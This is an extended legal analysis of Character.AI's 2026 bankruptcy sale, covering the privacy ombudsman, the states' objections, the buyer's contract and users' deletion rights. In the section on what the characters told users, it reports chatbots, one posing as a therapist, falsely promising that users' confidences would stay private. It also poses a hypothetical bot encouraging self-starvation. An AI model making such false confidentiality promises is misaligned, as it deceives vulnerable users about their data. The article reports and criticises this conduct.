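Section 332 sets out the ombudsman's job. The court orders the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcy cases, to appoint one disinterested person at least seven days before the hearing. The ombudsman can speak at the hearing and gives the court information about the proposed sale, which may cover:

- the debtor's privacy policy;
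- what privacy consumers would lose or gain;
- what the sale would cost them or do for them in other ways;
- alternatives that would reduce the harm.

The ombudsman must keep any personal information confidential and has no power to stop a sale. A judge can adopt the recommendations, change them or ignore them. Seven days would be very little time to study an archive like Character.AI's, although nothing prevents an earlier appointment.

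The law's main weakness is in the second step, because a company that never promised to keep data to itself can avoid the special rule altogether. Since 2005, lawyers drafting privacy policies have had good reason to include a business-transfer clause, which allows user data to pass to a new owner in a merger, sale or bankruptcy. Companies then rely on the clause when the US Trustee asks for an ombudsman. *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* (2025) reports that the cryptocurrency lender Celsius argued in its bankruptcy that its planned sale complied with its existing privacy policy.

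Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley (2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*) that users accept a privacy policy long before anyone is thinking about a sale. She thinks people deserve more protection and that, at a minimum, a seller should have to get its customers to opt in before their data goes to the buyer.

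There is also a reason to be stricter with bankrupt companies than with healthy ones. Bradley observes in *Privacy Theater in the Bankruptcy Courts* that a healthy firm may avoid exploiting private data because it fears lawsuits or a bad reputation, but that these worries matter less to a firm in financial distress. By the time Character Technologies put its chats up for sale, it had little reputation left to lose and a duty to raise money for its creditors.

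### The US Trustee's request

The US Trustee, which had an extended deadline, objected to the bidding rules on 27 October, four days after the states. It argued that the court could not approve any sale of customer data without first appointing an ombudsman. Disney did not seem to be buying personal data, but Character.AI was offering "substantially all of its assets", which included the platform and the data.

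The office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" because it reserved a right to "disclose" information in a sale of the business but did not mention a right to sell that information. The office also pointed out that the company had updated the policy on 1 July 2026, about three and a half months before it filed for bankruptcy and while it was looking for buyers. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed* (2026) quotes the objection paragraph by paragraph.

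At the second step of the statute, the court looks at the policy in force on the day of the filing. A company that saw bankruptcy coming could therefore rewrite its policy and rely on the new version, even for data collected under the old one. The US Trustee did not accuse Character Technologies of this, but asked it to put the earlier versions on record and explain how it had told users about the changes.

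According to Smalley, the office thought an ombudsman was especially necessary for minors' data, health data and "any information users would reasonably expect to be private". The last category is broader than the statute's personally identifiable information and describes the chats much better.

The company replied on the same day that its policy permitted the sale, so the law did not require an ombudsman. Read strictly, the statute gives it a decent argument, because the special rule applies only if the policy prohibits transfers, and a policy that is ambiguous about them does not obviously do so. The US Trustee could answer that someone independent should interpret the policy before the data is transferred, since the company has an interest in how it is read. The company nevertheless said it was willing to accept an ombudsman "under appropriate circumstances" and was negotiating with the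 US Trustee.

On 29 October the 39 states and the District of Columbia joined the US Trustee's objection in full. Their two-paragraph argument added a point about notice. The company's request for bidding rules had concentrated on the Disney licence, and the states said it was not "readily apparent" that the company also wanted to sell its entire platform. Rijo (2026), in *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman*, notes that the states had not put this on the record before. An ordinary user had little chance of noticing that their chats might be for sale if lawyers for 40 attorneys general found the plan unclear.

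At the hearing the next day, Judge Shannon did not order the appointment of a privacy ombudsman. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* cites a report by the legal news service MLex that he "strongly" encouraged the company to consider one. The US Trustee could not be sure of an appointment. *Furniture Co. Avoids Privacy Ombudsman For Ch. 11 Auction* (Zigterman, 2025) reports that in September 2025 a Delaware bankruptcy judge approved bidding rules for the sale of the online furniture retailer Walker Edison but declined to appoint an ombudsman.

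### The ombudsman

By 18 November the court had ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman after all. The US Trustee chose Lucy L. Thomson, a data privacy expert, and filed the notice that day, according to Jones's list of court documents. Oregon's press release spells her name "Thompson".

The order may not have settled the argument over the privacy policy. The company had already said it might consent to an ombudsman, and a judge can accept such an agreement without deciding whether the statute requires one. The company could therefore still argue at the sale hearing that its policy allowed the transfer.

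Rayfield's office announced that he had "secured" the appointment. The states helped, and had raised the possibility as early as 14 October, but the US Trustee made the first formal request.

Thomson's remit covers any planned sale of accounts, chats, sensitive personal data or "AI-related assets and platform operations", according to Nguyen (*Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026). Idaho's attorney general, Raúl Labrador, described much the same remit, according to Cedar News (*Bankruptcy court appoints privacy watchdog to review proposed Character.AI sale*, 2026).

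This is broader than the statute's list of names and addresses. It lets Thomson examine the chats even if someone argues that they are not personally identifiable information. It also covers the AI models, which the company says it trains on users' conversations. A model can sometimes reproduce personal details from its training data, so a buyer who received the models without the chat archive might still get some of what users wrote.

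Thomson had little time, though more than the legal minimum. She was appointed on 18 November, 15 days before the hearing then planned for 3 December and 19 days before the later date of 7 December. The company had named its opening bidder for the platform, at $10 million, only four days earlier, on 14 November.

Bids closed six days after the privacy ombudsman's appointment, so bidders probably had to price the chats without knowing what she would recommend. A cautious bidder would have offered less in case the court imposed strict conditions. A more optimistic bidder might have assumed there would be none, which would have given it a reason to oppose her recommendations at the hearing.

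Judge Shannon would find it awkward to ignore the ombudsman's advice without explanation. In the 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri addressed the ombudsman's recommendations and the states' objections in the same opinion.

On 30 November, North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, said the ombudsman would file reports before any sale, identifying privacy problems and proposing protections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). No report from Thomson was publicly known by 6 December, the day before the hearing was due to start.

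## The contract to sell the platform and its chats (November 2026)

Disney's licence did not include the app, so Character Technologies still needed a buyer for the platform. The bidding rules gave it until 14 November to name a second stalking horse. On that date it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed one day earlier.

### The offer

Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on certain debts, according to *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026). The debts included "cure costs", the overdue bills that must be paid before a buyer can take over a bankrupt company's contracts. The buyer's list had 55 contracts.

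The $10 million price was low for an app with 12 million monthly users. It was less than two months of the app's revenue at August's rate, and about 46 cents for each of the 21.6 million US accounts the company had counted in March 2025. But the app was losing $8–9 million a month, and a new owner would have to cover those losses or cut costs quickly. The price is therefore weak evidence of what the chats alone would sell for.

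If another bidder won, Smirks and Pangs would receive a break-up fee of $350,000, or 3.5 per cent of the cash price, the same rate as Disney's. There was no advance payment like Disney's, so a rival needed to pay only about $10.35 million to leave the creditors as well off.

The states asked the court to reject this fee too, according to *42 States Move to Block Character.AI* (Faisal, 2026). Their case was weaker than the one against Disney's terms, because no other bidder for the platform had come forward publicly and $350,000 was only a little more than the company lost in a day.

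### Who was behind the buyer

The notice of 14 November did not name the owners of Smirks and Pangs. In it, the company told the court that its only connection to the buyer was the contract. Outsiders could not check this claim without knowing who the owners were. The claim mattered because a judge has to find that a buyer dealt in good faith, and a secret link between the buyer and the seller's managers could prevent that finding.

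Investors often set up a new company to make a purchase, since this keeps the debts of the purchased business away from their other property, so it was not suspicious in itself that Smirks and Pangs was new. But the secrecy was harder to defend when the assets included millions of people's private conversations. The signed contract, filed two days later, revealed little more about the buyer. Kai McPheeters signed it for the buyer as "Authorized Signatory", and it listed the law firm Cooley as a contact for legal notices. The states complained that it named no parent company or investors, according to *42 attorneys general fight Character.AI’s plan to auction users’ chats* (Constantin, 2026).

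Judge Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as the stalking horse bidder on 24 November. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the company had tried to keep the backer secret and that the judge made disclosure a condition of his approval. The company then named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Octave Fund I, a venture fund managed by Octave Advisors, owns all of Smirks and Pangs, according to Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*.

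The owner's name came out on the day bidding closed, six days after the deadline for objecting to the choice of stalking horse. Objections were due on 18 November, four days after the notice and two days after the company filed the 60-page contract. If nobody had objected, the choice would have taken effect without a hearing.

Besides the fee, the status of stalking horse gave Smirks and Pangs some protection from late objections. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* ruled out late objections to a stalking horse, so anyone who thought Smirks and Pangs unfit to hold the chats was supposed to say so by 18 November, before learning who owned it. They could still object later to changes in its contract, and a judge would probably listen to a serious complaint based on a fact that the company had withheld.

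### What the buyer would get

The schedule of assets filed with the notice covered almost everything that Disney had not asked for:

- the website, the mobile apps and the brand;
- all the AI models, including their weights (the numbers that a model learns in training);
- users' account information and the content of their chats;
- advertising and analytics data;
- records of users' consents, their choices to opt out of advertising, and their age checks;
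- nine patents;
- the accounts through which the company earned money from other firms' advertisements.

A buyer that received all this could keep running the app and earning advertising revenue. It would also hold the chats and the advertising data together.

The consent and age-check records are useful to users as well as to the buyer. Without them, a new owner would not know who had opted out of advertising, and those users would have to opt out again. The owner would also have to work out again which users were children. But the age checks could involve face scans and identity documents, which would be among the most sensitive items in the sale if the records included any.

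These records could also make it harder for the buyer to deny knowing that a user is a child, for example if a record puts the user's age at 12. Some privacy laws protect a child only if the company has that knowledge, which is a difficulty in Kentucky's lawsuit.

### From the blank form to the signed agreement

On 5 November, before naming a buyer, the company filed a standard contract, drafted by its own lawyers, for anyone bidding on the assets outside Disney's licence. Rijo found that most of the commercial terms were blank and that the contract contained none of the nine conditions the states had set in October. The agreement that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November filled in the blanks and added more provisions about users.

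| Term | Blank form, 5 November | Signed agreement, 16 November |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Blank | Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC |
| Price | Blank | $10 million in cash, plus assumed debts |
| Deposit | Blank | $1 million, due by 18 November |
| Deadline for closing | 17 December | 31 December |
| Company's statements about privacy consents, age checks, minors and attorneys general | None | Included, but they lapse at closing |
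| Buyer's promises about privacy or safety after closing | None | None |

The blank form provided for an "as is" sale and gave the buyer almost no recourse after closing. Contracts of this kind normally let a buyer back out if the business suffers a "material adverse effect", meaning a serious loss of value before closing. The form excluded investigations, objections and public statements by attorneys general from that definition, so a bidder using it would have had to accept the risk of opposition from the states.

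Smirks and Pangs evidently wanted to know more about that risk. Unlike the form, the signed agreement contains statements by the company about its dealings with state attorneys general. The buyer's lawyers plainly considered privacy, but as a possible cost to their client. Their job was to protect the buyer, and the company's lawyers had no strong reason to bargain for users either.

Both sides kept the right to amend the agreement, so its terms could still change before the sale hearing.

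### What the clauses would mean for one user

Suppose a woman in California talked to a "therapist" character about her eating disorder in 2024 and then stopped using the app. In February 2027, after the sale has closed, she asks the new owner to delete the chat. Rijo describes four parts of the agreement that could affect her.

The first is the seller's statements about consent, age checks and minors. Lawyers call statements like these, in which a seller vouches for certain facts, representations. The buyer can normally refuse to complete the purchase if they turn out to be badly wrong. In this contract they expire at closing. This is common in bankruptcy sales, because the seller pays the proceeds to its creditors and soon has no money left for a buyer to recover by suing.

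The woman would lose little when the statements lapsed, because the company made them to the buyer and she could probably never have enforced them. They might have helped her indirectly before the sale closed, because a buyer that discovered the company had no valid consent for some of the chats could have demanded that the company leave those chats out. After closing, the buyer would still have the chats and would have no claim against the company over the missing consent.

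The second clause requires the sale order to let chats and account data move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". The woman would get no chance to refuse the transfer. The wording is broad enough to cover parents too, so nobody would have to ask for their consent to transfer their children's chats.

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company said the data was moving so that users could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories "without interruption". If it had to ask everyone first, most people would probably not reply, and many regular users would lose their characters.

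That argument applies well to the 12 million people who use the app each month, but poorly to the woman in the example. By the company's own figures, more than nine in ten of the people who have ever used the service are no longer active, so they have no service to interrupt. The company could have moved active accounts automatically and asked everyone else to opt in, but the contract doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

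The clause would not stop her from asking for deletion later, because it covers only the transfer of the chat to the new owner. But because of the clause, she would be safer asking before the sale closes. If Character Technologies deleted the chat in December, there would be nothing to transfer.

The third clause requires the sale order to find that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, has no liability for "any user interactions" with Character.AI before closing. If a "therapist" chatbot had encouraged a user to starve herself in 2024, she could not sue the new owner over it. She would have to pursue her claim against the bankrupt company, alongside its other creditors.

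If the buyer refused in 2027 to delete the 2024 chat, that would be its own act, after closing. The buyer might argue that the dispute is still about an earlier "user interaction", but this argument seems weak.

A federal appeals court in New York considered similar protection for a buyer in 2016, after the bankruptcy of General Motors. It held that the sale order did not protect the new company from claims about its own later conduct. It also refused to let the new company use the order against car owners whom the old company should have told about a faulty ignition switch but didn't. The ruling does not bind a judge in Delaware, but a former Character.AI user who later took legal action over her old chats could similarly argue that an order she never heard about should not block her claim. Character Technologies did not email its users about the case, and someone who quit the app in 2024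 would be unlikely to see a blog post about it in 2026.

The fourth clause is probably the most important for users. It requires that the sale order impose no obligations on the buyer without its agreement. The contract contains no privacy rules for the period after closing, so the order was the obvious place to add some, such as a duty to delete chats on request. If the judge imposed a duty that Smirks and Pangs had not accepted, the buyer could presumably withdraw from the sale.

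Judge Shannon can decline to approve the sale, or say he will approve it only with certain conditions and let the buyer decide whether to accept them. The company had good reason to want a sale by the end of December, so a refusal would be costly for the creditors. But a buyer that has spent money on lawyers and put down a $1 million deposit usually wants to finish the purchase, and would probably accept a cheap condition. Deleting chats on request should be fairly cheap. A ban on using any chats for advertising or training AI models would cost more, so the buyer would have more reason to resist it.

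### What privacy law would still require

According to Constantin, the states believed the deal left the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, free to disregard Character.AI's privacy policy and refuse deletion requests. This is a fair description of the contract, but it overstates the buyer's legal freedom, because a contract between two companies cannot cancel duties that the law places on one of them. Once it owned the platform, Smirks and Pangs would be subject to the same privacy laws as its competitors.

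California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the planned sale "illegal under federal and California law". He did not say what a new owner would owe users afterwards. But if those laws apply to the sale despite the bankruptcy, they should certainly apply to a buyer that is not bankrupt.

The woman in the example lives in California, where the consumer privacy law lets residents ask a business to delete personal information that it collected from them. The business normally has 45 days to respond, and it can keep some data, for instance when another law requires it to. The privacy law also requires a company that takes over a business in bankruptcy to tell users before it starts using their data in a materially different way.

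The new owner might answer that it bought her chat and never collected it from her. The sale order could give this argument some support if it declared, as is common, that the buyer was not the old company's legal successor. The argument would still be weak for a firm running the same app under the same name. A judge would probably not be impressed if the firm claimed her account as its property but denied the duties attached to it.

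Kentucky's new privacy law also includes a right to deletion, as do similar laws in many other states. European Union residents have this right too, which matters because most of the app's users are outside the United States. Some states have no general privacy law, so users there would have to rely on consumer-protection law, under which a company can face legal action for breaking its promises.

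It is less clear whether the old company's promises would bind the buyer. When Facebook bought WhatsApp in 2014, the Federal Trade Commission warned them that WhatsApp's privacy promises still applied. But Facebook bought the whole company, while Smirks and Pangs is buying selected assets under a court order meant to free it from the old company's obligations. The buyer could also publish a new privacy policy, which would clearly govern new chats. Applying it to old chats without asking users would be risky, because the commission has long treated such changes as potentially unfair or deceptive.

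The company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that Smirks and Pangs would keep up its "high safety and privacy standards". A regulator might later quote this against the new owner. But the statement doesn't mention deletion, and the states were investigating those same standards.

A federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, lets parents demand that an online service delete the data of a child under 13. The company says it will not transfer any accounts of under-18s, but children who signed up with an adult's date of birth could have their accounts passed to the buyer as adult accounts. The law applies if a service is aimed at children or its operator actually knows that a user is under 13. A parent's letter stating the child's age would make it hard for the new owner to deny knowing, but the parent would first have to find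 out that the account existed.

Users have little power to enforce these rights themselves. A Californian whose request is ignored generally cannot sue, because the state's privacy law allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches. She can complain to the state, but it may not act. In Kentucky, only the attorney general can enforce the privacy law. A deletion duty in the sale order would have applied to users in every state, and the states could have asked the bankruptcy court to enforce it without bringing a new case.

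Even a willing owner might not be able to remove everything, because deleting a stored chat would not remove what an AI model had already learned from it, and the models are part of the same sale. It is far from settled whether a right to deletion extends to a trained model, and companies rarely retrain one because a single user asks. If the woman's chat had gone into the training data, the new owner could delete her record, truthfully tell her so, and keep using a model trained partly on the chat.

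## The argument that Character.AI promised never to sell users' data (November 2026)

The states' best-known argument against selling the platform is that Character.AI had told its users it would not sell their data. They made it in a court filing, *The Coalition of States' Objection to the Debtor's Additional Stalking Horse Sale*, which Jones lists as docket number 219, filed on Friday, 20 November 2026. The Illinois Attorney General dates it to Monday, 23 November, the day Oregon announced the filing, but the docket is more reliable. The general deadline for objections had passed on 18 November, so the states presumably had an extension, as the US Trustee did in October.

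### The objection and its signatories

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia signed. Alabama, Arizona, Iowa, Massachusetts, Montana, Nebraska, New Mexico, Texas and Wyoming did not. Massachusetts's absence is surprising because it had signed the October notice, according to Rijo.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) also gives the total as 42, but in it Rob Bonta refers to "a bipartisan coalition of 45". Bot Mutiny noticed the mismatch but could not explain it. The larger number may have come from the states' objection to the Disney licence, which had a slightly bigger coalition of at least 42 states and the District.

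That objection was a separate document, which Giella dates to 11 November. Disney was not buying users' data, so the broken-promise argument applies only to the platform.

In the November filing, the states asked Judge Shannon to deny the proposed sale terms, reject Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, and refuse its $350,000 break-up fee. If he allowed a sale anyway, they wanted it to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data. According to Jones, they also wanted it to exclude the AI models trained on that data.

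The attempt to have the bidder rejected failed within days. The US Trustee and the privacy ombudsman had also objected to Smirks and Pangs, but they withdrew their objections once the company named Octave Advisors as its backer, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Giella cites. The judge approved the bidder on 24 November. He still had to decide in December whether to approve the sale itself.

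Some of the states' other complaints about the bidder still applied after Octave was named. The contract allowed foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would learn. The only employee the buyer had to hire was Character.AI's top lawyer, even though the company had told the court that it had no ties to the bidder. The judge would want to know whether the lawyer had a say in the terms of the sale, though the buyer might just want the person who knows the company's legal problems best.

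The states also complained that the company had told bidders about its safety failures and possible legal trouble without telling the court, the states or users. Sellers routinely give bidders confidential information, but in this case it meant the bidders might know more than the judge about whether the company had users' consent.

In public, the attorneys general asked for slightly different things. Dan Rayfield of Oregon said, "No court should sign off on that." Anthony Brown of Maryland urged the court "to change the terms of this auction", which implies he could accept a sale on better terms. Keith Ellison of Minnesota asked the court to protect children and consumers. Bonta made the strongest legal claim. He said Character.AI had "promised consumers that their data would not be sold" and that such conduct was "illegal under federal and California law".

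### The sentence in the privacy policy

The states base this argument on one sentence in Character.AI's privacy policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

1. The company told users that it did not sell their personal information for money.
2. A user could reasonably conclude that nobody would be able to buy their chats.
3. Smirks and Pangs would pay $10 million in cash for a group of assets that includes the chats.
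4. Selling the chats after telling users this would deceive them, which state consumer-protection law forbids, and a company in bankruptcy still has to obey that law.

The headline of Constantin (2026), *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, adds the word "never" to the sentence. The attorneys general also strengthen the wording. Illinois says the company told consumers that their information "would not be sold", which changes a statement about the present into one about the future and omits the words about money.

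The company could argue that "we do not sell" describes only what it was doing when it wrote the policy. But the FTC treated similar wording as a promise in a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading course. Gateway's privacy policy also used the present tense to say that it did not sell or rent customers' information without their consent, and the FTC accused Gateway of breaking that promise by renting out the data. Gateway settled, so no court ruled on the point, but most people would read such a sentence the way the FTC did, since a privacy policy would be of little use if it applied only to the day it was written.

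The words "for monetary consideration" are harder to interpret. An ordinary writer would have stopped at "we do not sell personal information". The extra words seem to come from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which defines selling as handing over data for "monetary or other valuable consideration". A company can therefore "sell" data without receiving money, for example by letting an advertising firm collect it in return for a service. A company that does this can say that it doesn't sell data for money, but it can't safely say that it doesn't sell data.

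Character.AI carried advertising, so it had a reason to word the sentence this way. According to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, the policy allowed the company to disclose data to advertising and analytics firms. The sentence was therefore probably a narrow statement about advertising. Few users would have guessed this, and the wording doesn't help the company much against the states, because $10 million in cash is monetary consideration.

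The California definition also excludes transfers of personal information as part of a merger or bankruptcy in which the buyer takes control of all or part of the business. If the company used "sell" in that sense, its sentence did not cover a deal like this one.

The states can answer that users don't read statutory definitions before they start chatting. This answer is good if the sentence was in the main policy, which every user was supposed to read. It is weaker if the sentence was in the separate Regional Privacy Disclosures, which ConductAtlas describes as a supplement on users' rights in particular places, because people who read such a supplement have more reason to expect legal terms.

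### The business-transfer clause

The same privacy policy has a passage headed "Business Transfers", which begins "We may disclose certain information". It covers negotiating and closing a merger, a financing, a sale of company assets, or the acquisition of all or part of the business. Bot Mutiny found the passage quoted in the US Trustee's objection of 27 October.

The biggest problem for the promise argument is that the policy, which said the company did not sell data for money, also said it might disclose data when it sold its assets. The two statements are consistent if the first is about everyday business and the second is about selling the company. Bot Mutiny concludes that the policy contains no promise against a transfer. Sydney Saubestre, the privacy analyst who wants users to opt in before a sale, reads it the same way. She told Smalley that the policy "reserves the right to disclose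 user data in connection with a sale", whatever users expect. She has no reason to favour the company, which makes her reading more credible.

The US Trustee was less sure, calling the policy "ambiguous". It distinguished between disclosing information and selling it, and the distinction has some merit. During negotiations, a seller often shows bidders some of its records under a confidentiality agreement so that they can decide what to offer. A clause about disclosing "certain information" describes this well, but it is a less natural way to tell people that another company will own everything they have written.

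But the clause also mentions the closing of a sale, when the buyer has finished reviewing the assets and is taking them over. Any disclosure at that point would presumably be of the data that goes with those assets. The company seems to have the better reading, though it could easily have written a clearer clause.

According to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, every privacy statement that the genetic-testing company 23andMe had issued since 2007 told customers that their information might be sold along with the company's assets and that the statement would still apply to the buyer. The company added a reference to bankruptcy in 2022. Character.AI's clause does not mention bankruptcy, and nothing in it binds the buyer.

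### Earlier versions and how users heard about changes

The business-transfer clause was in the company's policy before the update of 1 July 2026, which the company made while it was looking for buyers. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* describes an archived copy of the version dated 27 August 2025, which already allowed the company to "disclose certain information" in a sale of assets. The states would have had a much stronger case if the company had added the clause in the July update.

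ConductAtlas' *Business Transfer Data Disclosure* quotes the same clause from a copy of the policy captured on 8 May 2026. This adds little evidence, because ConductAtlas later withdrew its quotations of the policy after failing to find them in its stored copies.

The July update changed little of the text, though even one altered sentence could matter a great deal. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) counts one new sentence, three deleted and six altered, in a document of 308 sentences. It rates the update as neutral for users, but the differences it captured were mostly text from the app's menus, so the rating is weak evidence about the changes to the policy.

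| Version of the policy | Business-transfer clause | How users heard about it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 27 August 2025 | Not established in the case | Not established in the case |
| 27 August 2025 | Present | The company sent notices about new terms of service taking effect the same day |
| 1 July 2026 | Present | The US Trustee asked the company to explain |

The missing versions may be the most important ones, because users wrote nearly three years of chats between the website's opening in September 2022 and August 2025. If the 2023 policy had no business-transfer clause and said that the company did not sell data, people who chatted that year had a promise with no exception. A company cannot safely remove such a promise by changing the policy later. In the Gateway case, the FTC also objected to applying a new policy to information people had given under the old one.

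The company may well have had such a clause from the start, since most technology companies do. It wrote the older versions that the US Trustee asked for, so it should be able to find them easily. If they supported its case, it had good reason to produce them.

According to the states, the company told its proposed buyer that it kept records of where each model's training data came from and which policies and consents applied to that data. If those records are good, the company could probably sort at least some of the archive by policy version. The judge could then treat a chat from 2023 differently from one written in 2026.

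Users did pay some attention to the August 2025 changes. TechIssuesToday reports that the company sent notices about its new terms of service and that alarmed users posted screenshots on Reddit. Some feared the company was about to sell their data "to the highest bidder", the phrase Rayfield used fifteen months later. Their worry shows that a possible sale mattered to users, though the company might reply that it also shows users knew about the risk and carried on chatting.

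### What the characters told users

Some Character.AI chatbots made much clearer promises than the policy did. Two consumer groups, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested a chatbot that presented itself as a therapist. When they asked whether it would share what they told it, one reply was, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." The states included this reply in their October notice, and the US Trustee repeated it. Another chatbot said it would share nothing without the user's "explicit permission".

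A real therapist who made this promise would have a duty to keep it. The company can say that a character's lines are fiction and that every chat carries a disclaimer. It can also cite its privacy policy, which asks users not to include sensitive personal information, according to Terms.Law.

Neither reply is very convincing. A person who asks a chatbot whether it will share their secrets is usually asking about the real world rather than continuing the story. And it is hard to take seriously a company's policy against revealing anything sensitive when the company offers "therapist" characters.

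Courts have only begun to consider when a company is responsible for what its chatbot says. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger misled by its website chatbot about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But Air Canada used that chatbot to give information, whereas Character.AI's characters often play fictional roles, and users may have written their personalities.

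The chatbot's replies are also of little use under the bankruptcy rule for personal data, because that rule depends on the company's policy and a character's improvised answer hardly counts as one. They are more useful in a case under state law, where a court can consider everything a company's product told people.

### Deception under state law

State consumer-protection laws differ, but many courts follow a test that the FTC set out in 1983. Under that test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that would affect their choices. A state usually doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that a particular user read the policy and relied on it.

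Very few people read privacy policies, so nearly all users would fail if each had to show that they had read the sentence before confiding in a character. An attorney general can bring a case without showing that users read it.

The FTC's approach also helps the states with the ambiguous clause. If a statement has two reasonable meanings and one of them is false, the company is responsible for the false one. Suppose half of users would take the policy to mean "we won't sell your chats to anyone", and the other half "we won't sell your chats unless we sell the company". A sale could deceive the first half, even though the company intended the second meaning.

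The same ambiguity favours the company under section 363(b)(1), because an unclear policy may not count as one that prohibits a transfer. Character.AI's policy could therefore be vague enough to mislead people under state law without triggering the bankruptcy rule.

A more specific California law, the Online Privacy Protection Act, prohibits an operator from knowingly or negligently failing to follow its own posted privacy policy, although a negligent failure must also be material. This is a better basis for Bonta's claim that a sale would be illegal than the state's Consumer Privacy Act, which has an exception for bankruptcy transfers. He would still have to show that a sale would violate the policy when read as a whole, including its business-transfer clause.

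The states also argue, independently of the promise, that the chatbot service as a whole "appears to violate" their laws on unfair and deceptive practices. If they are right, a new owner could not lawfully run the business in the same way. But "appears to" is cautious wording, and apart from Kentucky's suit and Pennsylvania's case over medical characters, the states had mostly investigated the company without taking it to court.

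### Whether bankruptcy excuses a broken promise

Bonta said that "bankruptcy should not be used to sidestep these consumer protections". Federal law partly supports him. Section 959(b) of the judicial code requires a bankrupt company to manage its property according to the laws of the state where the property is. A bankrupt app therefore still can't lie to its users, just as a bankrupt restaurant still has to pass health inspections.

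It is less clear whether the same rule covers a company that is selling off its business. Some courts have held that section 959(b) applies only while a business is operating, and not to the sale of its assets. Bankruptcy law also overrides some private promises so that creditors can get paid. If Character Technologies had promised a supplier never to sell its office furniture, the court would probably allow the sale and leave the supplier with a claim for money. The company could argue that its promise to users is much the same.

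This argument has two good answers. A small share of a bankruptcy payout can't make up for a user's chats ending up with a stranger. Congress has also already treated personal data differently from furniture, by telling judges to consider whether anyone has shown that selling it would break other laws.

That instruction does not settle how much power state law has. In the 23andMe case, the *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) had separate parts on whether bankruptcy law overrides state limits on transfers in general and whether it overrides state limits on transferring personal data. The states in the Character.AI case could not assume that their laws would prevail.

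### Children's privacy and chatbot laws

The states' most straightforward argument that the sale would be illegal concerns young children. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act bars an online service from disclosing a child's personal information without a parent's verified permission. The FTC tightened its rules under the act in 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply. The new rules require companies to get a parent's separate consent for most disclosures to third parties, so a parent can let a child use an app without letting the company pass on the child's data.

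The company can't rely on the consent in its privacy policy for children under 13, because they can't give it. But the law does not protect teenagers. The policy describes the service as not designed for children under 13, so teenagers presumably opened most of the 2.1 million minors' accounts. For younger children, the states would still have to show that the service was directed at children or that the company actually knew a user's age.

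The company's plan to exclude minors' accounts from the transfer would remove much of this claim. The rest would concern children who said they were adults when they signed up, and their ages are the hardest to prove.

The promise argument may be stronger for minors than for adults. Madeline Pendley, a lawyer who has worked with families suing the game platform Roblox, told Giella that "No child can meaningfully consent to this." In most states a minor can cancel a contract, with some exceptions. A 15-year-old might therefore be able to reject the business-transfer clause, while the company would still be responsible for any misleading statement it had made to them.

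The states cited two FTC cases to show what a remedy might look like. In 2022, WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo had to destroy data collected from children under 13 through a weight-loss programme, along with any models built from it. The photo app Everalbum had to delete models built from its users' biometric data. Jones argues that Judge Shannon could do something similar with Character.AI's models. But the companies in both cases settled with the FTC, and none was selling its models to pay creditors. The cases show that deleting a model is a recognised remedy, but not that a bankruptcy judge should order it before anyone has proved a violation.

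The California release also mentions chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny. California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's has applied since November 2025, so the release presumably refers to newer laws in those two states. The two earlier laws deal with how a chatbot behaves and don't forbid a company to sell old chats. For example, they require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are talking to software.

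If the newer laws are similar, they would add little to the argument about Character.AI's promise, but they would matter more to the buyer. The company expected to close the sale around 31 December, so the new owner might have had one day before those laws applied.

### The company's reply

Character Technologies describes the deal as the transfer of a running service, "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It had told the court on 27 October that its privacy policy permitted the transfer and that it did not share the content of chats for advertising. It told users on its blog that their information "continues to be protected under our Privacy Policy", and reminded them that they could delete their accounts or export their data.

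Selling a service along with its users' data is different from selling the data alone. If a doctor retires and another doctor takes over the practice, most patients would rather have their records move than start again, but they would object if the retiring doctor sold the records to an advertising company. Smirks and Pangs was buying the app, the brand and the models along with the chats, so it was in a position to continue the service, as the new doctor would. California's exception for bankruptcy transfers seems to reflect the same distinction.

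But the doctor's successor has to keep the records confidential, and the November contract didn't require Smirks and Pangs to do the same. The company's description could stop being true a month after the sale. It also fits active accounts much better than abandoned ones.

One test of the description is whether Smirks and Pangs would pay the same price without the abandoned accounts. If it would, Character.AI could leave those chats out at no cost to its creditors. If it would pay noticeably less, part of the price was for the data itself, and Character.AI was selling some personal information for money after all.

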